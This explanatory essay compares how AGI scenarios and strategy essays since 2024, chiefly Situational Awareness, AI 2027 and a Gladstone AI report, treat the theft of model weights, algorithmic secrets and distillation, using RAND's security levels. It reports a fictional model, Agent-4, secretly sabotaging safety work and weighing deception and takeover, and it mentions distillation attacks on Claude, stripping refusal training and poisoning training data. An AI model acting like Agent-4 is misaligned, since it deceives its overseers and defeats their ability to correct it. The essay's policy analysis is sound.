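# How AGI scenarios and strategy essays since 2024 treat the theft of AI models

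## Model weights, theft and the writings compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best people at all of it. Since 2024 several writers have published long accounts of how such systems might arrive, or of what governments should do about them. Most describe a race in which American companies lead and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A trained AI model is a computer file that an intelligence service could steal, so anyone who writes about the race has to decide whether the trailing country steals the leading model. The answers range from near-certain theft to no theft.

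### What model weights are

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with an input to produce an output. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. RAND (2024), an American research organization, used "weights" in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to mean every parameter a model learns in training. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centers, described weights as massive matrices stored mostly in those centers, and said some labs still kept copies on researchers' laptops. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called a model "just a large file of numbers on a server" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024).

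Model weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a figure of two terabytes for the size of the weights, about what a portable hard drive holds. Moving that much out of a building in a month takes a steady six megabits per second, which many home internet connections can manage. The owner still has the original after a theft, so may not notice it, and nobody can recall the copy afterwards.

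A rival who wanted to rebuild the model from scratch would need the chips, data and methods that went into it. A thief with the weights needs much less: chips to run the model, and its architecture (the structure the weights fit into). RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) and thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The owner's safeguards no longer apply after the theft, because the thief can run the model unmonitored and, as Thiergart pointed out, strip out the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

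The large size of model weights helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot than an email. But companies have to serve commercial models to customers over the internet, which limits how far they can isolate the machines that hold the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. No one has attributed either leak to a state. Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish their weights for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them.

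### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), called them "algorithmic insights". The term covered new model designs and training recipes, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and ways to run it faster or get better answers from it. Such methods account for a large part of progress in AI. According to the report, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

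Secrets range from tens of thousands of lines of code to a few sentences that a person can memorize. Dean's measure for a serious leak is one kilobyte, roughly half a page, out of the ten most important kilobytes a company produces in a month. (Dean put the two terabytes of weights at around a million times that size, but on those figures they are two billion times larger.) The secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. Dean estimates that about a thousand staff at the leading American developers had broad access to them. An engineer who changes employers may take some along without stealing anything in the ordinary sense.

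A thief who takes a model's weights can use that model immediately, while one who takes secrets gains a better way to build models, including later ones, if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrated this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. The two kinds of loss overlap a little, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

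Distillation means collecting a strong model's answers to a great many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but it is contentious when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.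 They said the campaigns went back at least to late 2024 and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking the file that contains its weights. The distiller must pay to train a new model, which has its own weights. Distillation also requires a model that will answer the distiller's questions, so a system that a company keeps for internal use is out of reach unless someone gains access to the company's internal systems. Usage of the word "theft" is not settled. RAND's 2024 report listed distillation among the ways of attacking a model's weights, while most of the works compared below use "theft" to mean taking the file.

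### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use to discuss who might steal model weights and whether a company could stop them. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

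| Level | Attacker the developer must withstand | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal insiders | About 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
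| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | About 100, from several trades | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what states bring because they cover only the specific operation, leaving out the infrastructure, legal cover and access that an intelligence service has built up over decades. Insiders fit the scale badly, since a disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but may already have access to the weights. RAND placed insiders at SL3 because guarding against them takes a similar investment to guarding against a criminal syndicate.

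RAND made more cautious claims for its higher security levels. It said that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but said only that a system at SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them. "State-proof" security, a common phrase in these writings, means roughly SL5.

Other authors have adapted RAND's scale, and the same number does not always mean the same thing. Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* set separate levels for weights and for secrets. It required a 95 percent chance of holding out against an attacker who tries to get the weights in under two months, a stricter test than RAND's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also created a separate set of levels for secrets, with 44 routes of attack, six of them new. Aschenbrenner praised RAND's report but quoted Google DeepMind's scale, which runs from 0 to 4, so a 4 in *Situational Awareness* corresponds to RAND's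 SL5.

### Why an intelligence explosion raises the stakes

The owner of a stolen model normally releases a better one within months, and the thief falls behind again. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do China little good. Theft matters more to writers who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed it up further. *AI 2027* measures this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of ten, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A country that steals such a model gets automated researchers as well as a product, and can start the same feedback loop on whatever chips it has. Aschenbrenner feared this case most, partly because without a lead to spare, there would be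 no time for safety work. Writers who expect AI to improve at a steadier pace have less reason to single out any one theft.

### Scenarios and strategy essays

The works that treat these questions are either scenarios or strategy essays. A scenario describes one possible future, usually with dates, so its writer has to choose which events happen. A strategy essay argues for a policy. It can discuss theft as a risk, with or without a probability, and need not say when a theft happens or whether it succeeds.

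The best-documented scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of them, Eli Lifland, discussed the method in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. They wanted a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and Lifland accepted that every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. Picking the likeliest event at each step does not solve this problem, because it leaves out any drastic event with, say, a 3 percent chance of happening each month, even though the chance of that event happening at least once in three years is about two in three. On broad matters such as timing, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and government involvement, the group tried to write what it thought most likely. For details, it chose something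 specific even if it was unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AIs have in the story.

Some works mix the genres. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* as a scenario but offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Anthropic built a policy essay around two scenarios for the US–China contest in 2028, one of which has the democracies well ahead. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures for officials to test their assumptions against, so none of them is a forecast.

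*Situational Awareness*, which the national security law publication Lawfare described as book-sized, is the earliest work in the table. *Superintelligence Strategy* followed nine months later. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* reuses the fictional companies of *AI 2027*, including the American leader, OpenBrain, along with OpenBrain's model Agent-2.

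| Work | Authors | Genre | Treatment of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Strategy essay | China will probably take the secrets and the weights unless the government secures the labs |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Strategy essay | Rival superpowers can steal models; the threat of sabotage keeps the peace |
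| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Scenario | China steals Agent-2's weights in early 2027 and narrows the American lead |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | AI Futures Project | Scenario | China, with spies in the American companies, steals Agent-2's weights |
| Essay on AI leadership in 2028 | Anthropic | Strategy essay with two scenarios | Chinese labs keep close through distillation and evasion of chip export controls |

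All five works concern the future of very advanced AI, treat the rivalry between the United States and China as central, and give a definite account of how the trailing country catches up or might do so. Works on the same subject that contain no theft also belong in the comparison. A work counts as one of these only if no state takes a model's weights anywhere in the full text, including footnotes and supplements. Reading a summary is not enough, because authors often put their security reasoning outside the main story. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, left most of theirs to Dean's supplement.

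## Situational Awareness and the case that theft is near-certain without state security

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could spend trillions of dollars on chips and power stations and gain nothing lasting if China could copy the results. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he describes American companies that hoped to build AGI within the decade but guarded their work about as well as ordinary startups do.

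### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the fact that a trained model is a file. He expected AGI to be one too, which would let a foreign state match decades of American work by copying it. He asked readers to imagine Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is loose, because a copied model does nothing without chips to run it on.

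Aschenbrenner also expected China and other rivals to "wake up to AGI" within a few years, after which AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency. These agencies would devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to the effort and might even send special forces. The rest of his argument depends on this forecast, which Dwarkesh Patel questioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essay. Patel doubted that Xi Jinping would react to an AI model's test scores, or even to an AI product with $100 billion in revenue. Aschenbrenner agreed that the question was when Chinese and American officials would see superintelligence as decisive for national power. He thought the American security establishment would be paying close attention by 2026 or 2027.

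To show what agencies can do once they care, Aschenbrenner listed operations that states or lesser attackers had already carried out. Hackers had broken into iPhones using only a phone number, infiltrated a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no outside connection, and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also cited a Google engineer who stole AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes, exporting the notes as PDFs and uploading them. Google did not notice at the time, and Aschenbrenner thought the engineer was caught only because he went on to start prominent companies in China. These examples support the claim that determined attackers reach well-guarded targets, but none involved the theft of a model's weights.

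Aschenbrenner thought companies could not hold off such an effort alone. Microsoft has far more security staff than any AI startup, yet Russian hackers had recently stolen its executives' emails. He relied on one unnamed "high-level security expert" for the odds of a theft. The expert thought that even after an all-out private security effort, China would "likely" be able to steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance down to single-digit percentages.

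Aschenbrenner thought theft was close to certain for the labs as they stood in 2024, which he thought could barely stop amateurs. For a company that did all it could to prevent theft, he claimed only that it was "likely" if China made it a top priority. That claim rests on one estimate with no published reasoning behind it.

Governments have powers that companies lack. They can vet staff intensively, imprison people for leaking, put military-grade protection around data centers and draw on agencies such as the NSA that know how other states attack. Aschenbrenner admitted that he was no specialist and referred readers to RAND's 2024 report, but he gave a sample of what he thought state-proof security would involve:

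- data centers with no connection to outside networks, including the ones that run finished models as well as the ones that train them
- researchers working only in secure rooms of the kind used for classified material
- security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave
- approval by several people before anyone runs any code
- continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency

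He also conceded that the government's own record was imperfect. Two of his examples of successful espionage, the clearance files and the nuclear program, are break-ins at governments. RAND's cautious claim for SL5 is also weaker than a claim of single-digit odds of theft. The evidence that a government would protect the weights better than a company is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

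In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner turned the recommendation into a forecast. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because, he wrote, "No startup can handle superintelligence."

Aschenbrenner thought that protecting model weights from theft by states would take many years, because it needs new hardware and a different data center design, and he considered AGI a real possibility in three or four years. If the work started late, the United States would reach the edge of superintelligence with years of security work still to do. It could then press on and let China steal the result, or wait and risk losing its lead.

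Aschenbrenner still saw some hope of preventing theft. He thought Chinese leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so the labs only had to stay ahead of the espionage China was actually conducting. Companies could resist ordinary industrial espionage on their own by copying the practices of secretive hedge funds, but they would need the government's help as the attacks grew more serious.

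### Why secrets came before weights

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. Weights would need state-proof security only once they were the weights of an AGI. But he believed the labs were already working out how to build AGI, so those methods needed the same protection years earlier.

Aschenbrenner measured the value of the secrets in computing power. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. (The eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited works out to 2.8-fold a year.) American labs had stopped publishing their best work, and he expected them to be years ahead if they could keep it secret. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times the computing power and a four-year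 lead a hundred times, which is the range he gave. He guessed that American controls on chip exports roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. On those figures, a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

Aschenbrenner also thought algorithmic secrets mattered because labs were running out of text to train on. Past this "data wall", he thought, a larger cluster of chips would not produce a better model. Labs were trying to get around it with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and AI-generated training data, and a country without the new methods would be stuck however many chips it had. He called the loss of algorithmic secrets probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

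Situational Awareness predicted in June 2024 that the United States would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China "in the next 12-24 months", or by June 2026. It states this twice without qualification, but a third passage says only that without better security the country "may well" irreversibly supply China with the breakthroughs. The security chapter gives no date for the theft of weights, but it says the labs were not on track to protect them even from North Korea by the time AGI arrived. Outsiders would find the dated prediction hard to check, because a Chinese lab that stole a method and one that worked it out independently may publish the same results.

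The leak Aschenbrenner described could happen without an elaborate operation. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, researchers talked at parties in San Francisco, and a rival company could hire someone who knew the methods. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Even so, he thought labs could protect their secrets. Perhaps dozens of people at a lab needed the details of a given breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor that many. Some trading firms keep their edge although an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Their example shows that a company can keep secrets from competitors, but keeping them from a state that has made them its top target is harder.

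Aschenbrenner worried much less about the theft of models that existed at the time, such as GPT-4, than about his worst case, the theft of a model that could do AI research itself, just before an intelligence explosion. China could put the stolen model to work on AI research at once, even if its own labs had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. Each country would then know that a few months' advantage in superintelligence might decide a war. He expected China to race ahead without safety precautions, which would force the United States to race too. Even if the United States won, it would have had to accept enormous risks of losing control of the AI.

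The same reasoning applies to the computers that run models for users. Aschenbrenner expected these to outnumber the computers used for training, so a company would be under great pressure to run its automated researchers on them during an intelligence explosion. The weights would then be on machines that he thought companies were likely to guard less well. He also wanted to keep the weights from terrorists and smaller states, and he saw isolated data centers as one defense against an AI escaping its developers' control.

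### Slower research and a shorter lead

Some people objected that strict security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replied that each lab has a reason to avoid a slowdown its competitors escape, but that the country gains if all of them accept it. Using a 10 percent slowdown as an example, he argued that the United States would do better to move more slowly and keep its advantage than to lose all of it to immediate theft.

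Whether a security slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much would otherwise leak. If a rival would get everything, even a 50 percent slowdown is worth accepting, but if it would get only a twentieth of each year's advances, a 10 percent slowdown loses more progress than it protects. Aschenbrenner did not offer 10 percent as an estimate of how much state-proof security would slow a lab, and the measures on his list would probably slow it more than that. He also argued for starting early because he thought the government would eventually insist on extreme security, and a lab that had to adopt it all at once would lose more time than one that had built it up gradually.

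Aschenbrenner doubted others' claim that America would stay ahead even if its secrets or weights leaked, because it would be faster in other ways. This was partly because he thought China might build data centers faster and be less cautious. If theft put the two countries level on models, either advantage could be enough for China to win.

Aschenbrenner added that the size of the lead matters as well as who has it. With a lead of one to two years, a country could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligence was safe, develop defenses against newly invented weapons, and give human leaders time to make decisions. It could do none of this with a lead of one to two months. This argument would matter even to a reader confident of an American win, but it assumes that the leader would spend the extra time on safety, which he did not argue in this chapter.

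Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal whatever China could. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the United States tries hard to stop smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons, even though its own arsenal would remain far larger than theirs.

### Gladstone AI's version

Ten months later, Harris and Harris (2025) published a longer and more alarmed treatment, *America's Superintelligence Project*. They credited Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a government superintelligence project into the mainstream and examined what such a project would need. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and researchers at AI labs. Many passages in the published version are blacked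 out. In a TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reported that the brothers said the full version had circulated in the Trump White House.

Aschenbrenner predicted leaks, but Harris and Harris judged that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs already. They advised readers to assume that the Chinese government knew every algorithmic secret the labs had and had passed them to Chinese companies. Until the labs were secure, they wrote, "there is no lead for us to lose," and speeding up American research would help China at least as much as the United States. The claim that there is no lead fits the facts best if it is about methods. An American lead in chips would survive the leak of every secret, and Harris and Harris cited the head of DeepSeek as saying that export controls on chips were the main limit on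 Chinese progress.

Their evidence is mostly testimony from unnamed people. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence gave them the judgment about penetration. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. That is a much larger claim than RAND's count of one or two leaks in total, and the public version of the report gives no case that a reader could check. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights, and said the company left them open for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security. Harris and Harris acknowledged security had improved somewhat over the previous year, but thought it was still far too weak to stop a state.

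Harris and Harris had better evidence than Aschenbrenner for the value of a single secret. DeepSeek had published three fairly simple techniques that, by their account, made its training more than ten times as efficient. This supports the claim that a short description of a method can be worth a tenfold increase in computing power. It also shows that a Chinese company could find such methods and publish them, which weakens the claim that China would fall far behind without theft. Harris and Harris accepted this, calling the Chinese labs genuine contenders even without espionage.

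Sabotage is the largest addition Harris and Harris make. "Lock Down the Labs" is about copying, and RAND's 2024 report also left out attacks meant to destroy equipment. Harris and Harris visited a data center with former special forces soldiers, who judged that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could shut down a $2 billion site for six months or more. They described a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, disables the lab's computers in a way that is hard to trace, and lets Chinese companies finish the work. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, considered theft followed by sabotage the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

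Sabotage also undermines protection against theft. If an attacker destroys a well-guarded data center during a race, its owner has to stop work or move to a less secure site. Harris and Harris concluded that protecting the weights requires protecting the buildings too. Many of the parts inside come from China, and the authors considered some of these parts possible routes for spying or sabotage.

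They also considered passive defense insufficient. Every experienced operator they interviewed told them that a secure project would need its own counterintelligence unit, running offensive operations against foreign spies from the start. They also wanted the United States to deliberately slow China's progress, and they ranked this above securing the labs, which they ranked above any further progress toward superintelligence. They admitted that such operations could lead to escalation, but argued that private companies would provoke rivals anyway by building what the companies themselves describe as a superweapon.

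Harris and Harris wrote much more than "Lock Down the Labs" did about what happens if security succeeds. They reported that AI control researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent, and rarely lower. Security failures could cause a loss of control, because an attacker who tampered with the training data might plant a hidden instruction in the model. A project that avoided both theft and loss of control would leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Harris and Harris therefore wanted a chain of command, modeled partly on the one for nuclear weapons, in place before the project began.

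They were also less confident in government than Aschenbrenner. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that a government department could run such a project day to day. They proposed a public-private partnership, with the Department of Energy as the most likely overseer and private investors paying for much of the work. The government would supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Perrigo described the report as neither for nor against a national project, and most of its recommendations would apply without one.

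The lead times that Harris and Harris report are as discouraging as Aschenbrenner's. A security expert who works with the leading labs thought reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers. Teams studying whether an existing data center could reach SL5 had provisionally concluded that it could not. Harris and Harris also took seriously the risk that security would slow research. They wrote that falling behind China is equally bad whether the cause is theft or security rules that hold back American researchers, and they wanted the government to help pay for tools that make secure work faster.

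In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepted most of this diagnosis but thought a full program on the scale of the Manhattan Project might not be necessary. He proposed three tiers, with almost no regulation for low-risk models and government-audited data centers, cleared staff and state secrecy for the most dangerous ones. Companies would keep building the models, and the government would share the cost of protecting them. This would be cheaper than nationalizing the work, but someone would have to identify the dangerous models before they were trained, because secrecy about methods has to start by then.

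### Will China try?

Richard Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* makes the most direct published objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast of Chinese behavior. It questions whether the Chinese state would recognize the importance of AGI and go all out for it. Hanania does not object to tighter security, and calls some of the security proposals low-hanging fruit. But he argues that governments often copy what their peers consider normal instead of calculating their own advantage, and that China might do the same with AI. He cites genetic engineering, which supporters of the technology had long warned China would use to gain an edge. When the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, China sent him to prison for three years.

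Hanania feared that the essay could bring about the race Aschenbrenner warned of, because if American officials came to treat AI as mainly a military matter, Chinese officials would do the same. Patel had raised a version of this worry in the interview, and by Hanania's account Aschenbrenner called it a tough tradeoff and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania found this answer inadequate because he was worried about the essay's influence on American policy, whoever read it in China. He would have preferred the labs to improve their security quietly. He added that if superintelligence was only two or three years away, as Aschenbrenner thought, China had little time to notice and catch up.

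Hanania's doubts about China weaken Aschenbrenner's worst case more than his dated prediction that secrets will leak. A special forces raid or a billion-dollar operation to steal the weights would require Chinese leaders to believe in AGI, but secrets could leak without that belief, through gossip, job offers and routine industrial espionage.

Some early evidence went against Hanania. China announced a one-trillion-yuan AI investment in January 2025, and Harris and Harris cited reports that DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets. Both suggest that Chinese officials had begun to treat AI as strategic within about a year of the essay. This evidence does not settle whether American talk of a race influenced those officials, which was Hanania's main complaint.

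A second criticism concerns Aschenbrenner's remedy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay published online, argued that his framing was dangerous because it put national security so far above other concerns. It also faulted him for giving too little thought to a pause in AI development and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. An agreement to stop development that both sides could verify would remove much of the reason to steal models. But Harris and Harris reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They allowed that cooperation might become possible later if chips could be made to report reliably on how their owners used them.

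Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover has also drawn criticism. Dubach's 2026 review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It found that commercial deals and looser export controls had moved American policy away from the security response he expected. This does not affect his argument that security is poor, but it weakens any plan that depends on Washington reacting in time.

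"Lock Down the Labs" also leaves out distillation, a gap its critics mostly passed over. Aschenbrenner considered stolen files and stolen methods, and every measure he proposed guards one or the other. However well a company protects its weights, customers who buy access to the model can collect its answers and use them to train another model.

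## AI 2027 and the single theft that shortens the American lead

Like Aschenbrenner's work, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues describes the theft of files and methods and gives distillation little part in how China keeps up. In the scenario, China steals the weights of one model, Agent-2, in February 2027, and OpenBrain notices the same morning. By October the American lead is down to about two months, and a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using a newer model that its safety researchers distrust.

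### China waits for a better model

Early in the story's 2026, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for research, and its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without it. The executives realize that security now matters more, because China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 percent if it stole Agent-1's weights. A year earlier, the worst they had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people, roughly SL2. The company is working toward SL3 and has hardly begun to defend against states.

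In AI 2027, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind the American leader. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its smuggled, older and domestically made chips are harder to work with. In mid-2026 the country's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a national AI effort. Chinese companies start sharing methods, data and chips in a group led by DeepCent, which soon uses almost half the country's AI computing power. They still fall behind on algorithms, because their weaker models are less help with research.

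In AI 2027, Chinese spies inside OpenBrain have regularly passed on secrets for years, yet DeepCent stays six months behind. Harris and Harris argued that once the labs' secrets leaked, the United States had no lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues give leaked secrets a smaller effect, because in their scenario China is short of chips and of strong models to help with the research.

The Chinese intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, a far more complex operation than their usual collection of secrets. By then OpenBrain's security has reached SL3. The agencies think they can succeed, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. If they steal Agent-1 in 2026, they immediately get a useful research assistant. If they wait, they may get a much better one, or find that OpenBrain's security has become too strong to breach.

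In AI 2027, China waits to steal a model until OpenBrain has Agent-2, which in January 2027 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, but Chinese spies know what it can do. In February the company shows it to the US government, where officials are most interested in its hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at this than the best people, but thousands of copies can run at once. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President instead adds security requirements to its Defense Department contract. Chinese leaders then order the theft, and the new requirements come too late to stop it.

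Russia also tries to steal the model and fails, because it waited too long and had not put enough effort into infiltrating the right places. An agency that expected many opportunities would steal each good model as it appeared. China leaves Agent-1 alone and steals Agent-2 because it believes it will get only one chance.

### From the theft to the October vote

An AI agent that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic spots the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs clearly point to a state operation. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and makes preventing another theft their first priority.

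The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. China now has 40 percent of its AI computing power at one site beside a nuclear plant. It has cut the site off from outside networks and divided up the work inside. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

By May, American officials consider the weights well protected. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-3, is about ten terabytes, and the company has closed many of the fastest connections out of its data centers. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but the intelligence agencies are confident they would see the preparations. Secrets are harder to protect because OpenBrain's staff still go to parties in San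 Francisco and share houses with people from other AI companies. One remaining spy, who is not a Chinese national, also keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the government finds the spy by wiretapping employees.

DeepCent has by then deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but it advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent is about two months behind.

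Doves in the Chinese leadership want to try harder to steal weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data center, while hawks want to move against Taiwan, whose factories make most American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

In September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. The company's researchers find signs that the model is quietly sabotaging safety work and thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They fear that a pause would give China the lead and control of the future.

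In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee it. Researchers and executives who want to continue make the same argument to the committee. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with physical attacks, or by negotiating a treaty at the last moment. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes to keep racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, it votes to slow down, and OpenBrain uses the little time it has to build a safer system.

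Lifland told AXRP that China is close behind at this point in the scenario because of the theft. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* lists the theft among the scenario's lessons because it shortens the American lead, which increases the pressure to compete.

There are reasons to race besides the theft. The *Summary* adds that the OpenBrain and defense officials making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. They also have no proof that Agent-4 is misaligned, which would be a reason to continue whatever the size of the lead. But without the theft, DeepCent would have started 2027 about six months behind with no model as good as Agent-2, and a pause of two or three months would not have seemed to put the lead at risk.

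The short lead also limits the hopeful ending. OpenBrain has too little time to check whether its safer system works, and the story ends well because the system happens to work. Lifland said the group tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that allowed this and seemed realistic.

Some of the security measures in the story also make it harder to catch a misaligned AI. When OpenBrain's staff have to get security clearances, the company sidelines or fires some employees who are sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. It later puts Agent-4, which is misaligned, in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high.

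### Dean's forecast of security levels

The scenario's security levels come from Dean, who was then studying computer science at Harvard and specialized in forecasting chip production. Lifland said Dean also wrote or helped write the parts of the story that deal with security. The forecast gives security levels for each company's weights and secrets, and estimates how many OpenBrain employees have broad access to recent secrets and how many of them are spies or are leaking under pressure.

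| Date | Size of weights | OpenBrain: weights / secrets | DeepCent: weights / secrets | OpenBrain staff with access (compromised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 TB | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1,000 (5) |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1,500 (10) |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2,000 (20) |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 300 (3) |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 200 (1) |
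| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 100 (0) |

Dean put American startups at level 2 for weights in 2024 because he assumed about a thousand of their employees worked with the weights every day, which made insiders hard to guard against. He thought Google might already be at level 3. He expected companies to reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centers, because by then their models would speed up research enough to be worth protecting.

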